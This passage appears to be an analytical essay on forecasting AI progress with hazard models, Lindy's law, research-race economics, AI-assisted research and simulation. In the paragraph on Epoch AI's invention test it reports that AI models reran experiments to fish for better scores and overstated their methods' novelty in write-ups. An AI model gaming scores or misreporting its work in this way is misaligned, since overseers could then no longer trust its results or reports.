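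The starting date is just as disputable. The next table applies the Jeffreys formula to Alexander's list, without counting any landmark that marks the start of the record.

| Start of record | Later arrivals | Years to 2026 | Chance of none in the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 4 | 59 | 80% |
| 2010 | 3 | 16 | 55% |
| 2017 | 2 | 9 | 49% |
| 2019 | 2 | 7 | 41% |

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates when AI will match humans at virtually any cognitive task. Davidson started the record at the date before which failures aren't informative about later chances of success. Davidson mainly used 1956, when the field held its founding conference at Dartmouth, with 2000 as an alternative. By the same principle, the long wait from 1967 to 2010 belongs in the record only if its causes could return. If slow computers caused it, a forecaster can reasonably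 leave it out.

The record since 1967 also fits a constant hazard badly. If the rate had never changed, the chance that all four later arrivals came in 2010 or afterwards would be (16/59)^4, or about 1 in 185. The rate may have risen, perhaps because far more people now work on AI. But Alexander's list also favours recent advances. It includes nothing between 1967 and 2010, although researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that trains all these networks, in 1986.

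### Lindy's law and Gott's rule

A forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend can still use its age. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's lifetime. There is then an even chance that the trend is in the first half of its life and will last at least as long again. More generally,

chance of lasting at least Y times its present age = 1/(1 + Y).

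Gott first used this reasoning on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. The rule implied a 50% chance that the wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

For Alexander's seven years of scaling, the rule gives a 7/9 chance that scaling lasts another two years, and hence the 22% chance that it ends within that time. The implied hazard is 14% a year now and falls to 7% a year if scaling lasts seven more years.

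*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains that Lindy's law has two incompatible versions. In one, the median remaining life equals the present age, while in the other the mean does. Astral Codex Ten states the law as an average, but its 22% chance that the trend ends within two years comes from the median version, in which the mean remaining life is infinite. The mean version gives a survival chance of (7/9)^2 over the same period, so the chance that the trend ends is about 40%.

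The estimated hazard can fall even if the trend isn't getting sturdier. Ord shows that a constant hazard of unknown size produces the same pattern, because each year of survival makes the higher hazards less believable. This is the same gamma calculation as before, with the end of the trend as the event and none observed so far. For zero events, Sevilla and Erdil's formula is identical to Gott's, while the Jeffreys prior gives a (7/9)^0.5 chance that the trend survives two more years, or a 12% chance that it ends. The same seven years can therefore yield a 12%, 22% or 40% chance of an end within two years.

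The estimated hazard of a new arrival also falls while no new driver arrives. With two arrivals in seven years, it starts at 2.5/7, or 0.36 a year, and after three more years without an arrival it drops to 2.5/10, or 0.25. If drivers came at regular intervals, as the waves in chip density did, the true hazard would rise as the next one became due, so a falling estimate would be wrong.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation no longer holds once the forecaster knows the age, and that the forecast should then depend on how long things of that kind usually last. To illustrate this, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, but he would have lost all six bets.

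Gott tested the rule on the 44 New York plays running when his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95% ranges he gave. But Ord shows that for anything observed at random moments, doubling the present age gives an estimate that is too high as often as it is too low. This is true even of human lives, although the estimate for any one person is usually far off. A good success rate across a mixed sample is therefore weak support for applying the rule to one trend.

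Caves still considers the rule the best available when a forecaster cannot identify a relevant time scale. AI has several, such as the time needed to build data centres and the limits on how fast spending can grow. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters who model these inputs expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. For anyone who trusts such a model, its forecast is a better guide than the 22%.

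### Exhaustion and arrival

A plateau requires two things to happen. The current driver must run out, and no successor must have arrived. Each has its own hazard. If both hazards are constant, with μ (mu) for exhaustion and λ for arrival, the current driver runs out first with probability

μ/(μ + λ).

The average wait for a successor is then 1/λ, or 3.5 years at 0.29 arrivals a year. If the successor arrives before the current driver levels off, there is no plateau.

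Alexander's 22% already includes the chance that no new driver arrives, so multiplying it by that chance would count it twice. The trend began in 2019 and has already continued through one change of driver, from pretraining to reasoning, so it would end only if the current driver ran out and nothing replaced it.

The forecaster can separate the two hazards by applying Gott's rule to reasoning training alone, which was about two and a quarter years old at the end of 2026. The table combines the result with the Jeffreys estimate from two arrivals in seven years, on the assumption that the two events are independent.

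| Years ahead | Reasoning training has run out | No new driver has arrived | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 72% | 22% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | 25% |
| 3 | 57% | 41% | 23% |
| 5 | 69% | 26% | 18% |

The chance of a plateau two years from now is 25%, close to Alexander's figure. The two methods differ more at five years, when this one gives 18% and applying Gott's rule to the whole trend gives 42%. They differ because Gott's rule assumes that a trend never restarts once it ends, while here a late driver can end a plateau. The 18% is somewhat too low because it ignores the chance that the new driver also runs out. The table also assumes that pretraining contributes nothing by itself. If pretraining still adds 6 points a year to the ECI, losing the gains from reasoning would lead to a slower regime rather than a plateau.

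The two events may well be linked. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that developers have little reason to risk trying a new method while the old one works. Once it stops working, they would try the many proposals they already have, which Alexander expects to take a few months. The arrival hazard would then jump at that point, and the average gap would be far shorter than 3.5 years. Lu and colleagues' study of computer science papers is evidence against this, since it suggests that a successful driver draws researchers away from the alternatives.

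Alexander also uses Lindy's law to estimate when a successor will arrive. The Transformer is nine years old, so by this rule there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, there is a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within five. The same rule applied to reasoning models gives a 57% chance of a comparable driver within three years, almost the same as the 59% from the gamma formula.

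These dates refer to inventions, and an invention may take years to speed up progress. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up computing power, which developers would not need to repeat. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), however, says that overcoming a limitation that requires a major breakthrough could take many years, because some new algorithms show their full benefit only at large scale and developers must adapt them to existing hardware and software. A forecaster who estimates λ from invention dates should therefore add a separate delay before capability starts to rise.

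### Evidence from other technologies

AI has had too few drivers to give a reliable base rate, so forecasters can look to other technologies. The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which was expanded until 2020 to cover 38 technological trends. It looked for jumps that put a technology at least ten years ahead of its previous trend, and classed jumps of a century or more as large. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that clear, large jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites this work as evidence that the base rate for a sudden jump in AI is fairly low, but adds that a big enough paradigm shift could invalidate the comparison.

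That rate measures something much rarer than the arrival of a new driver, so it doesn't show that a new driver within three years is almost impossible. OpenAI's first reasoning models were only about nine months ahead of the older ECI trend when they were released. Even AlexNet, which convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend covered only two years.

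Changes in the rate of progress correspond more closely to new drivers. Grace counted at least one sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The airspeed record, for example, rose by 16 miles per hour each year until the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should raise their estimate of the chance that a new driver has arrived when a model lands far above the trend.

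Such findings are hard to convert into a rate for AI because AI moves much faster than most technologies in the collection. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. At that rate, the expected number of such jumps among Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models is 0.24. The same study's base rate of 0.1% a year gives an expected number of only 0.004 over four years, which is lower by a factor of 60.

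AI's history includes long waits, such as the two AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed. Historians usually date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. A constant hazard of 2/7 gives only a 2% chance of a 13-year wait like the second winter, while the Jeffreys formula gives 7% because it allows for the true rate being low. But capability can keep improving during a funding winter. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace.

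### Remembering only the successes

Lists of past breakthroughs leave out most of what people tried. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions for its study, many from questions on Facebook and Quora, and people answering such questions tend to think of famous successes. A reply in the forum discussion of Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* describes a similar problem with a list of unusually fast technological achievements. The list omitted the many projects that failed, and the achievements on it still took more than 50 years on average.

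Omitting failed methods does not bias λ, the arrival rate of drivers that work, but it does bias judgements about whether a particular candidate will succeed. If researchers promoted twenty methods as the next driver over seven years and two succeeded, λ is still about 0.29 a year, but a newly promoted method has only a 10% chance of being the next driver.

The choice of field biases the estimate of λ upward, since people forecast AI progress partly because AI has recently advanced quickly. Suppose new drivers arrived at a rate of only 0.1 a year in every field of technology. About 16% of fields would still see two or more in any seven-year period, and those fields would attract the most attention from forecasters. Someone who looked only at a field with two arrivals in that period would estimate a 41% chance of none in the next three years, when the true chance was 74%.

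## Arrival rates when research effort is rising

A constant arrival rate takes no account of how many people are looking for the next driver. Peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019, and AI models now do part of the research themselves. A forecaster can let the hazard depend on this effort:

λ(t) = λ₀ · E(t)^θ / D(t).

Here λ₀ is today's hazard, and E is research effort, scaled so that today's level is 1. The exponent θ (theta) determines how much extra effort raises the hazard. Doubling the effort doubles the hazard if θ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if θ is 0.5. D is the difficulty of the next advance, which also starts at 1.

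### Effort against difficulty

If effort grows at a continuous rate g and difficulty at a continuous rate d, the hazard grows at the net rate c = θg − d. The chance of an arrival within t years is then

1 − exp(−λ₀ · (exp(ct) − 1)/c).

Take a hazard of 0.3, effort growing at a continuous 40% a year, a θ of 0.5 and constant difficulty. Effort multiplies by 7.4 over five years, c is 0.2, and the chance of an arrival in that time is

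1 − exp(−0.3 × (exp(1) − 1)/0.2) = 1 − exp(−2.58) = 92%.

At constant effort the chance is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. The table keeps the growing effort and adds growing difficulty.

| Growth in difficulty per year | Hazard after five years | Arrival within two years | Arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 52% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 49% | 86% |
| 20% | 0.30 | 45% | 78% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 42% | 69% |
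| 40% | 0.11 | 39% | 61% |

If difficulty grows at 20% a year, it exactly cancels the extra effort. In the last row, the hazard falls so fast that the driver has a 22% chance of never arriving. But the chances of arrival within two years differ by at most 13 percentage points across the table, so a short forecast depends much more on today's hazard than on its growth.

Difficulty need not rise smoothly. If researchers find the easier drivers first, it jumps each time one arrives. Let each driver be twice as hard to find as the one before, and let effort grow as above. Each arrival then halves the hazard, and rising effort takes 3.5 years to double it again, so in the long run drivers arrive at an average rate of

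0.2/ln 2 = 0.29 a year.

This matches the rate implied by two arrivals in seven years. If effort stopped growing, the average wait would double with every driver, from 3.5 years to 7 and then 14. A steady record of arrivals may therefore already depend on rising effort. If forecasters estimate a rate from such a record and then raise it for future growth in effort without also raising difficulty, they count that growth twice.

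### Research races

Economists have used hazards of this kind since the 1970s to study firms racing for a patent. In *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979), each of n identical firms pays a sum x at the start, which gives it a hazard h(x) of making the discovery, with eventually diminishing returns to spending. The firms work independently, so their combined hazard is n · h(x).

This gives θ a concrete meaning. If h is proportional to the square root of spending, doubling every firm's budget raises the total hazard by 41%, while doubling the number of firms doubles it. Extra money for a few large AI developers may therefore raise the hazard by less than the same money spread over many new ones. But this comparison assumes that developers' efforts succeed or fail independently. Developers who hire from the same pool and read the same papers will often try the same idea, and a second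 attempt at it adds little to the total hazard.

Competition also affects research effort. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation of *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them wins, instead of all at once, and found that each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. AI developers pay salaries and computing bills monthly, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's model. In both models, discovery is expected sooner when there are more competitors.

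Part of the hazard may not depend on the race. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) models breakthroughs in climate technology as arriving at a background rate plus a rate that depends on the market value of the prize. If a third of the 0.3 hazard for AI were background, the 92% chance would fall only to 89%.

Loury's hazard, like the formula at the start, is memoryless. A team with ten years of failed attempts has the same chance of success as a newcomer with the same budget. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, makes the hazard depend on both current effort and a stock of knowledge, which grows with past effort and decays as people forget or leave. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty*, similarly make the arrival of better green technology depend on accumulated research.

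The stock of knowledge delays the full effect of new effort. Suppose current work contributes 0.1 to a yearly hazard of 0.3, knowledge contributes the other 0.2, and knowledge decays at 20% a year. If effort suddenly doubles, the hazard rises to 0.4 at once and then gradually approaches 0.6, with half of the remaining increase taking 3.5 years. The chance of an arrival within three years is 74%, compared with 83% if the hazard had doubled immediately and 59% with no extra effort. Doraszelski notes that experiments still in progress can serve as the stock, which would suit a field where training runs last for months.

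### Ideas that get harder to find

*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, 1992) makes the research race part of a theory of economic growth. Innovations arrive at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, and each multiplies productivity by a fixed factor. Average growth is therefore the arrival rate times the logarithm of that factor, as in the regular chain of S-curves. In the basic model, innovations never get harder to find, so a permanently larger research workforce means permanently faster growth.

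The historical record goes against this. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Davidson cites a broader finding from the same work that the effective number of American researchers grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

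Such evidence does not determine θ and D separately. If the pace stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, E^θ/D did not change, so difficulty rose 18-fold if θ is 1 but only 4.2-fold if θ is 0.5. Both pairs give the same forecast as long as effort keeps growing at its old rate, but their forecasts differ if effort jumps, which AI assistance could cause. A sudden tenfold increase in effort would multiply the hazard by 10 if θ is 1 and by 3.2 if θ is 0.5.

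Charles Jones's growth model of 1995 ties difficulty to the level of technology A:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ · L/A^(1 − φ), so A^(1 − φ) does the work of D. If φ is below 1, as Jones argued from the twentieth-century record, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder.

### What counts as a trial

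Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* applies these ideas to forecasting by treating AI research as a series of trials, each of which could produce human-level AI. The forecaster chooses a probability for the first trial, and every failure lowers the probability for the next. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(300 + n).

If each calendar year is a trial, 64 of them had failed between 1956 and 2020. Multiplying the chances of failure for the following 16 years leaves a simple fraction:

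chance of success by 2036 = 1 − 363/379 = 4.2%.

Laplace's rule, which starts from a first-trial probability of one half, gives 20%. Davidson considers that starting probability much too optimistic for such an ambitious technology.

A trial can also be a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, or a 1% increase in the computing power used in the largest training run. The first-trial probability has to change with the definition of a trial. For researcher-years, Davidson set it so that a field growing at 4.3% a year would get the same forecast as under calendar years. AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, which gives about two and a half times as many trials per year as 4.3% growth.

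| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, record starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate almost quadruples from top to bottom, and the change of unit accounts for only part of this increase. Counting compute gives about 10% if the record still starts in 1956 and the first-trial assumptions stay the same. Most of the remaining increase comes from putting half the weight on a later start, which discards most of the failures.

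The compute figures also need a forecast of spending, because a forecaster who counts effort instead of calendar years has to predict the effort first. Davidson considered two possible costs for the largest training run in 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. By my arithmetic, the first adds about 770 trials to the 4,100 since 1956, and the second about 1,470.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum summary, objects that a "first trial" is too unclear an event to have a sensible probability. Davidson responds to the general worry about trials by arguing that nobody has to believe in them literally, since the rule is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total input required. That answers the worry about literal trials, but the forecaster must still choose the first-trial probability by judgement, and Davidson calls it the most important input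 to the model. The objection is weaker for drivers, because some have already arrived and the forecaster can estimate a rate from them.

The choice of unit matters just as much there. The Jeffreys formula from the last section works in any unit, so T and t can measure research effort instead of years. The next table again uses two arrivals in seven years and covers the following three years. The calculations assume that effort has long grown at a continuous rate of 40% a year and will continue to do so.

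| What the clock counts | Chance of no new driver in three years |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 41% |
| 1% increases in total effort | 41% |
| Square root of effort, added up over time | 16% |
| Effort, added up over time | 4% |

The first two rows agree because total effort growing at a steady rate has the same number of 1% increases every year. Davidson's researcher-year trial therefore assumes that rising difficulty exactly cancels rising effort. Under that definition, a field benefits from growing faster but not from being larger. The last row assumes that difficulty doesn't rise, and it counts two and a half times as much searching in the next three years as in the previous seven. Two arrivals are far too few to show which measure is right.

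### AI as a research input

Research effort now includes work by AI models, which may be growing much faster than the number of researchers. In November 2026, Cotra tried to infer how much this work adds, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute has not sped up, algorithms must have more than doubled their pace, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times the old one. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.
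2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × compute).
3. If experimental compute has not sped up either, labour must rise by the square of the increase in pace, which means 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Holding the new pace for several months requires still more labour, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold.

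The first step follows from adding growth rates. If algorithms supplied a share s of the old growth, an overall speed-up of S requires their pace to multiply by

1 + (S − 1)/s.

For a doubling, a share of one half gives 3 and a share of two thirds gives 2.5. The 46% estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 3.2, just above Cotra's range.

How much the fourth step adds depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research inputs had to grow at a continuous rate of 40% a year to sustain the old pace, they would have to grow at 100% a year to sustain a pace 2.5 times as fast. If labour has to supply the whole 60-point difference, and research inputs rise only with the square root of labour, AI's contribution must multiply by 3.3 every year. That contribution would start at 6.25, the square of 2.5, and pass 10 in about five months.

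Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain, and the result does change a lot with the inputs. The next table shows results for different weights on labour and for overall speed-ups across METR's plausible range. The calculations leave out the fourth step and use the assumption that algorithms supplied half of the old growth.

| Overall speed-up | Labour weight 0.3 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.7 |
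|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 214 | 25 | 10 |

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Cotra notes that this figure matches the calculation well, but many other self-reported figures would also have fit the table. The calculation also fails if something other than AI caused most of the acceleration, such as Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning.

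Cotra imagines tenfold labour here as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, rather than as ten times as many staff. Extra staff would duplicate work and wait for one another. In terms of the research races, speeding up the researchers avoids some of the duplication that pushes θ below 1.

The acceleration may feed on itself through a loop that Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), breaks into three stages: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR's assessment made Davidson much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate gain on the ECI had brought a large gain in labour. For the second stage, a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute rules out the view that compute already holds everything back, though it could do so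 later. The third stage looks slightly stronger, since some recent gains came because progress was easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning.

In the hazard formula, the first two stages determine how much E rises with capability, and the third depends on θ and D. If doubling capability quadruples AI labour, and effort is proportional to the square root of labour, effort doubles. Progress then speeds up only if difficulty, measured in the same way, less than doubles.

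Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of the compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks the loop might or might not sustain itself once that happens. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September, before METR's assessment, that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. METR's assessment makes the first stage look stronger than the public evidence did, but it provides much less evidence about how fast difficulty rises.

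### Epoch AI's invention test

Asking AI to invent something is a more direct way to measure it as a research input. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours each, and asked each to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

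Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were. A laboratory using such agents would have to check everything, which would offset some of the labour they save.

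The training data of two newer models probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, so implementing a known idea was also an obstacle.

This comparison covers only one task and one human invention, and it is harsh on the models because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked well enough to publish. Most human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would not produce such a method either. Without a group of researchers attempting the same task, the 15% figure does not show how far the models fall short of a typical expert.

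The finding is also consistent with Cotra's tenfold estimate. Epoch AI tested agents working alone from idea to finished result, while Anthropic's researchers can choose the direction themselves and hand over the parts that models do well. A model that cannot invent a method may still let a person test ten ideas in the time it used to take to test one.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) isolates one of those parts. Models designed a series of experiments for a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the best human expert to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). That multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no such break, so here too, whether progress has accelerated depends on the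 unit of measurement.

Better experiments ease the compute limit in Cotra's second step. If researchers got 2.3 times as much from the same compute, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would take 2.7 times the labour instead of 6.25 times. This reduction would not apply if the labour estimate already includes better judgement.

### Refinements and new drivers

TasteVal supplies the research problem, but a new driver of AI progress usually begins when someone chooses a different problem. If AI is much better at improving a known method than at finding its replacement, the pace of refinement and the arrival rate of new drivers need separate multipliers.

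Several reports suggest that current AI models are better at incremental work than at inventing new methods. Prime Intellect ran recent models on an open-ended optimisation task without internet access and found that no run produced a fundamentally new method, and that the winning ingredients all resembled existing ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that agents excel at engineering optimisation but show limited novelty over long projects. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

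These tests reward a higher score within a limited budget, and combining known tricks is often the best way to raise the score. Few human researchers would produce a new paradigm under the same conditions. The results are therefore good evidence that AI speeds up refinement, but weaker evidence that it does not help find drivers.

Aggregate data could help, but only if they separate new drivers from refinements of existing ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of slope in discoveries across many problems, with January 2026 as the candidate breakpoint. It counts any advance in public knowledge, including a more efficient version of an old algorithm, so a surge of refinements would appear as an acceleration even if no new driver were closer to arriving.

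AI research can raise the chance of a plateau, rather than lower it, if it speeds up work on the current driver of progress but not the search for a successor. Suppose the current driver running out and a successor arriving each have a hazard of 0.29 a year, so either is equally likely to come first. If AI triples the speed at which researchers use up the current driver, the chance that it runs out first rises from 50% to 75%, while the wait for a successor still averages 3.5 years. Progress would be faster until the driver ran out, and a forecaster who extrapolated that faster progress would miss the higher risk of a plateau.

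The opposite case assumes that ideas for drivers are plentiful and testing them is the slow part, which is roughly Alexander's view of existing proposals. AI would then help the search as much as refinement. With Cotra's weights, ten times the labour and unchanged compute give 3.2 times the effort. From a starting hazard of 0.3, the chance of a new driver within three years would rise from 59% to 80% with a θ of 0.5, and to 94% with a θ of 1.

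Extra labour helps less if an idea shows its value only at large scale. Davidson raises this possibility for algorithmic progress in general, and it seems especially relevant to drivers, since scaling up pretraining was itself a driver. TasteVal's experiments were limited to 40 hours on a single H100 chip, and skill at that scale may not carry over to predicting which methods will work in a training run thousands of times larger. For such drivers, E depends mainly on how many large runs developers can afford, and faster researchers do not increase that number.

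## Turning the parts into a forecast

After choosing hazards, slopes and sizes for the drivers, a forecaster has to combine them. Few realistic combinations have a simple formula, so forecasters usually simulate them. A computer generates thousands of possible futures that follow the assumptions, and the forecaster counts how often each outcome occurs.

### Simulating many futures

Each simulated future, or run, takes five steps.

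1. Draw the hazards and slopes from ranges that reflect how uncertain they are.
2. Draw the date when the current driver fades.
3. Draw the date when a successor arrives, and its size.
4. Trace capability along the resulting path, repeating steps 2 and 3 until the last date of the forecast.
5. Save the path and start again.

To draw a waiting time from a constant hazard, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(u)/hazard. Suppose the current driver has an exhaustion hazard of 0.25 a year and the first random number is 0.60. The driver then fades after 0.511/0.25 = 2.04 years. If a successor has an arrival hazard of 0.5 a year and the next random number is 0.45, it arrives 1.60 years after the fade. If the ECI rises 14 points a year before the fade and 6 points a year after it, it rises 34 points in the first three years of this run.

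The forecaster reports the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of the saved paths at each date, plus the share of runs that contain a plateau. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate a share of 13.5% to within about 0.7 percentage points. More runs would reduce this sampling error, but not errors caused by bad assumptions.

Epoch AI used this procedure in a 2023 model of when AI might cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Each run drew values for inputs such as growth in spending, the pace of algorithmic progress and the computing power required. The probability for a given year was the share of runs in which the available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeded the requirement. This probability was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Within each run, spending and algorithms improved smoothly towards a limit, so the spread came entirely from step 1. A model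 of successive drivers adds a second source of spread, because two runs with identical hazards can have very different histories.

### The average path is a straight line

In the simplest version, drivers arrive at a constant rate of λ a year, and each immediately adds μ doublings of capability. (Earlier, μ was an exhaustion hazard; here it is a size.) The expected number of arrivals in t years is λt, so

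expected gain = λμt doublings.

This is a straight line on a log scale, like the single exponential. Both forecasters would also estimate its slope the same way, by dividing past doublings by past years. Splitting the trend into drivers therefore does not change the central forecast. In Aghion and Howitt's growth model, the logarithm of output also rises in a straight line on average.

What the drivers add is the spread. The number of arrivals follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so

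standard deviation = μ · √(λt) doublings.

With λ = 0.5, μ = 3 and a four-year horizon, the expected gain is 6 doublings and the standard deviation is 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2.

| Drivers arriving in four years | Chance | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | none |
| 1 | 27.1% | 8-fold |
| 2 | 27.1% | 64-fold |
| 3 | 18.0% | 512-fold |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | at least 4,096-fold |

A single exponential with the same slope predicts 64-fold growth, which is also the median here. But average capability grows by a factor of exp(14), or about 1.2 million, because a few runs with many drivers dominate the average. Forecasts of this kind should therefore give the median or the average logarithm of capability.

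The spread depends on how large the drivers are. Eight small drivers a year, each adding 0.1875 doublings, have the same expected total of 6 doublings in four years, but the standard deviation falls from 4.2 to 1.1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise argues that when overall progress depends on many separate subproblems, a jump in one of them often barely moves the total. This holds only if the jumps are largely independent. One discovery that caused jumps in many subproblems at once would count as a single large driver.

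The straight-line result also requires a constant arrival rate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, so improvements arrive increasingly often. In their model, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which is best read as the point where the model stops applying. They keep the initial average growth rate the same and vary only the size of each improvement.

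| Size of each improvement | Average date (months away) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Larger improvements make both early and late dates more likely, and here they also make the average date later. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement in AI research.

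Uncertainty about the hazards widens the spread further. With a record of two arrivals in five years, the Jeffreys prior keeps the average rate at 0.5 per year but raises the chance of no arrival in four years from 13.5% to (5/9)^2.5 = 23%. The standard deviation rises from 4.2 doublings to 5.7. Uncertainty about the size of the drivers matters less in this example. If the rate is known and sizes vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the standard deviation of the total rises only from 4.2 to 4.7.

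Li and colleagues found a similar effect for long delays. When the strength of the feedback is known and each improvement doubles capability, 95% of runs reach the critical date within 32 months. When the strength is uncertain, 15% of the cases that reach that date take more than five years, even with no randomness in the arrivals. A simulation that skips step 1 will therefore usually be overconfident.

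### A two-state forecast in ECI points

The forecast must also account for the current driver, because progress can continue while a successor is on its way. Suppose the ECI gains 14 points a year while a driver is live and 6 when it is exhausted, the slopes that Epoch AI measured for models with and without reasoning. Suppose also that the exhaustion hazard is 0.25 a year and that the arrival hazard is 0.5 a year once the driver is exhausted. This arrival hazard is higher than the 0.29 implied by two arrivals in seven years, on the assumption that developers would then turn quickly to ideas they had set aside. All four numbers are illustrative.

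In the long run a driver is live for 0.5/(0.25 + 0.5) = 2/3 of the time. Starting from a live driver,

chance of a live driver after t years = 2/3 + (1/3) · exp(−0.75t).

Adding this up over three years gives 2.40 years with a live driver, so

expected gain = 6 × 3 + 8 × 2.40 = 37 points.

Extending the straight line gives a gain of 42. The driver has a 47% chance, exp(−0.75), of not fading during the three years, in which case the gain is exactly 42. The median gain is about 41. The gain is below 26.5 in the worst tenth of runs, because a driver fades early and its successor is slow to arrive.

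The next table halves and doubles each hazard in turn. The straight line would gain 42 points in three years and 140 in ten.

| Assumption | Three-year gain | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.2 | 117 |
| Exhaustion hazard 0.125 | 39.4 | 127 |
| Exhaustion hazard 0.5 | 33.8 | 104 |
| Arrival hazard 0.25 | 36.2 | 108 |
| Arrival hazard 1 | 38.4 | 125 |

Over three years, the exhaustion hazard moves the forecast by 5.6 points and the arrival hazard by only 2.2. The arrival hazard never applies in almost half the runs, and in most of the others it has little time to affect the result. Over ten years, their effects are closer in size. So for a short forecast, time is probably better spent studying how much room reasoning training has left than guessing what will replace it.

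The slope after exhaustion matters about as much as the exhaustion hazard. If progress stopped completely instead of slowing to 6 points a year, the three-year gain would fall to 33.6 points.

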